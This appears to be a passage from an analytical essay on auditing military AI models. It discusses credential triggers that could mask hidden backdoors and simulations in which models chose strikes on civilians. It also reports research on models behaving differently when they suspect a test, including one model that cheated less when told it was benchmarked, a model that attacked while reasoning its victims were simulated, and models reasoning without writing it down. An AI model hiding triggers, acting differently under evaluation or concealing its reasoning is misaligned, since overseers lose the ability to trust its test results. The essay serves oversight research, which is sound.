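A credential such as SudoLM's key works like a hidden trigger, except that the developer has disclosed it. An auditor can therefore test the developer's statements about what the credential is, what it unlocks, and who can issue or withdraw it. Without that disclosure, the auditor may not know there is anything to test.

An auditor with the army's credential could therefore confirm that the documented permission works as described, but could not rule out a second, undocumented one. Testing 100 possible triggers with each of 100 possible beneficiaries, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations and would still miss an undocumented permission whose trigger wasn't on the list.

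Training a model to recognize a documented credential could help conceal a hidden permission. If an auditor finds signs of conditional behavior inside the model, the developer can attribute them to the credential. This is one reason to keep the access decision outside the weights, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. An auditor who finds that a model responds to secret signals has better grounds for suspicion if the model was not trained to recognize a credential, because there are fewer innocent explanations.

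An army that buys a conditionally trained model should ask for the credential, the training data and the model as it was before the conditional training. Developers may be reluctant to hand these over, but without them the army has to trust the developer's claim that the model has no other triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in the company's own models as low. It also lists as a limitation that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find than the company expects.

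### Whether the help is lawful

A model could pass all nine tests and still give an analyst an unlawful target list, because the request was permitted and the model complied. The army therefore also needs to test the same credential and request in different situations. For example, an ammunition depot might stand alone in one version and next to a hospital in another.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models choose targets when they act as military commanders. Each simulation had six fictional nations in an air war, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use infrastructure such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three general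 models, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on purely civilian sites are unlawful, while strikes on dual-use sites can be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three real attacks of the same kind. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected casualties for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stops after one question would miss this increase. The region made little difference.

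Simulations with at least one civilian strike had about five on average, whichever model was in charge, so the models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians. Retaliation among the six nations may explain why one strike was usually followed by others. Because strikes cluster in this way, those within a simulation aren't independent, and 30 simulations are closer to 30 trials than to the thousands of decisions they contain.

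The results probably overstate how readily these models would recommend attacking civilians in real work. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and a real staff officer would not normally be given a list of options that includes a refugee camp. The study also had no human players for comparison and tested no military versions of the models. But an army could apply the same method to its own model, with the analysts' credential in place.

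In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article for the law blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing the model alone isn't enough. Shoker once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. They point out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or support for military decisions. They want states to test the whole system before using it, including the data, screens, officers, chain of command and pace of work. They also want independent overseers to be able to audit the technology and how people use it, and states to publish enough for public scrutiny.

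A rushed reviewer may approve whatever the system suggests. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. An army could test for this by inserting known mistakes, such as a clinic labeled as a barracks, into practice target lists and counting how many its officers catch with 20 seconds per target and with five minutes. If they catch few in 20 seconds, the army should slow the reviews down or stop relying on them, even if the model scores well on its own.

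Shoker and Dorsey would also require states to prove, before deployment, that a system can operate within the law. That seems right in principle, but no test can anticipate every situation in a war, and officers without AI make mistakes too. A more practical standard would be that officers using the model make fewer unlawful choices than similar officers without it. Shoker and Dorsey add that a military with better tools may be held to a higher legal standard, because it must take whatever precautions are feasible. If a model can easily check for nearby schools, an army may have to use it for that.

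### Who can run these tests

The people best placed to criticize a system usually can't see it when it's on a classified network, and they can't check the Pentagon's test results for Claude Gov. The Pentagon's own capacity to look for harm to civilians has also shrunk. According to its annual report, cited by Shoker and Dorsey, the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. According to the same report, new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an exercise. Nobody has independently verified that figure, which measures speed rather than accuracy.

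Private test sets, such as EdgeRunner's 221 questions from veterans, make results harder to check. But if the questions are published, a developer can train a model on them until it passes. Drinkall published the full list of actions and the prompts, which lets anyone repeat the test but also lets a developer use them to raise its score. An independent body could keep the questions private, run them on every supplier's model, and publish the scores with a few sample questions.

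Some outside assessors get access to models with reduced safeguards, but this access isn't guaranteed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and UK government testers, and AISI has tested both Mythos 5 and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards off. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

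The nonprofit METR also tested Mythos 5.1, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface, and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It tested Mythos 5.2 through the same interface and received some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Both assessments examined how much the models could contribute to AI research, so they don't show whether vetted users get too much help with hacking or biology. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries, though METR approved the final text.

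### Models that suspect a test

Even an assessor with full access has to consider whether the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's testing of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

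Considering the possibility of a test doesn't mean that the model concluded it was in one or acted differently. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a tool that examines the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse.

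A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task and a couple of days' work. But if a military model reacted similarly, 3,000 trials without a failure would bound its failure rate only when it thinks someone is testing it.

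The suspicion could also distort results in the other direction. A model might refuse a genuine analyst because it thinks the request is a trap, which would make false refusals look more common than they are. Or it might help a stranger because it assumes nothing in a test is real, much as models marked more targets when Vals AI told them the war was a game.

Bad behavior in a test still matters when the model assumes the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, without good grounds, that its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the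 model reasons that it is in a simulation, so a failed test deserves more weight than a passed one.

Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps less than it used to. AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can reason this much without writing could also suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals. They could then look for unwritten suspicion, or suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

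An army controls the network its analysts work on, so it could also mix test requests into their ordinary traffic, using real credentials and realistic files, and intercept the answers before anyone could act on them. These tests would be harder for the model to distinguish from real requests, but the testers would need the same clearances as the analysts.
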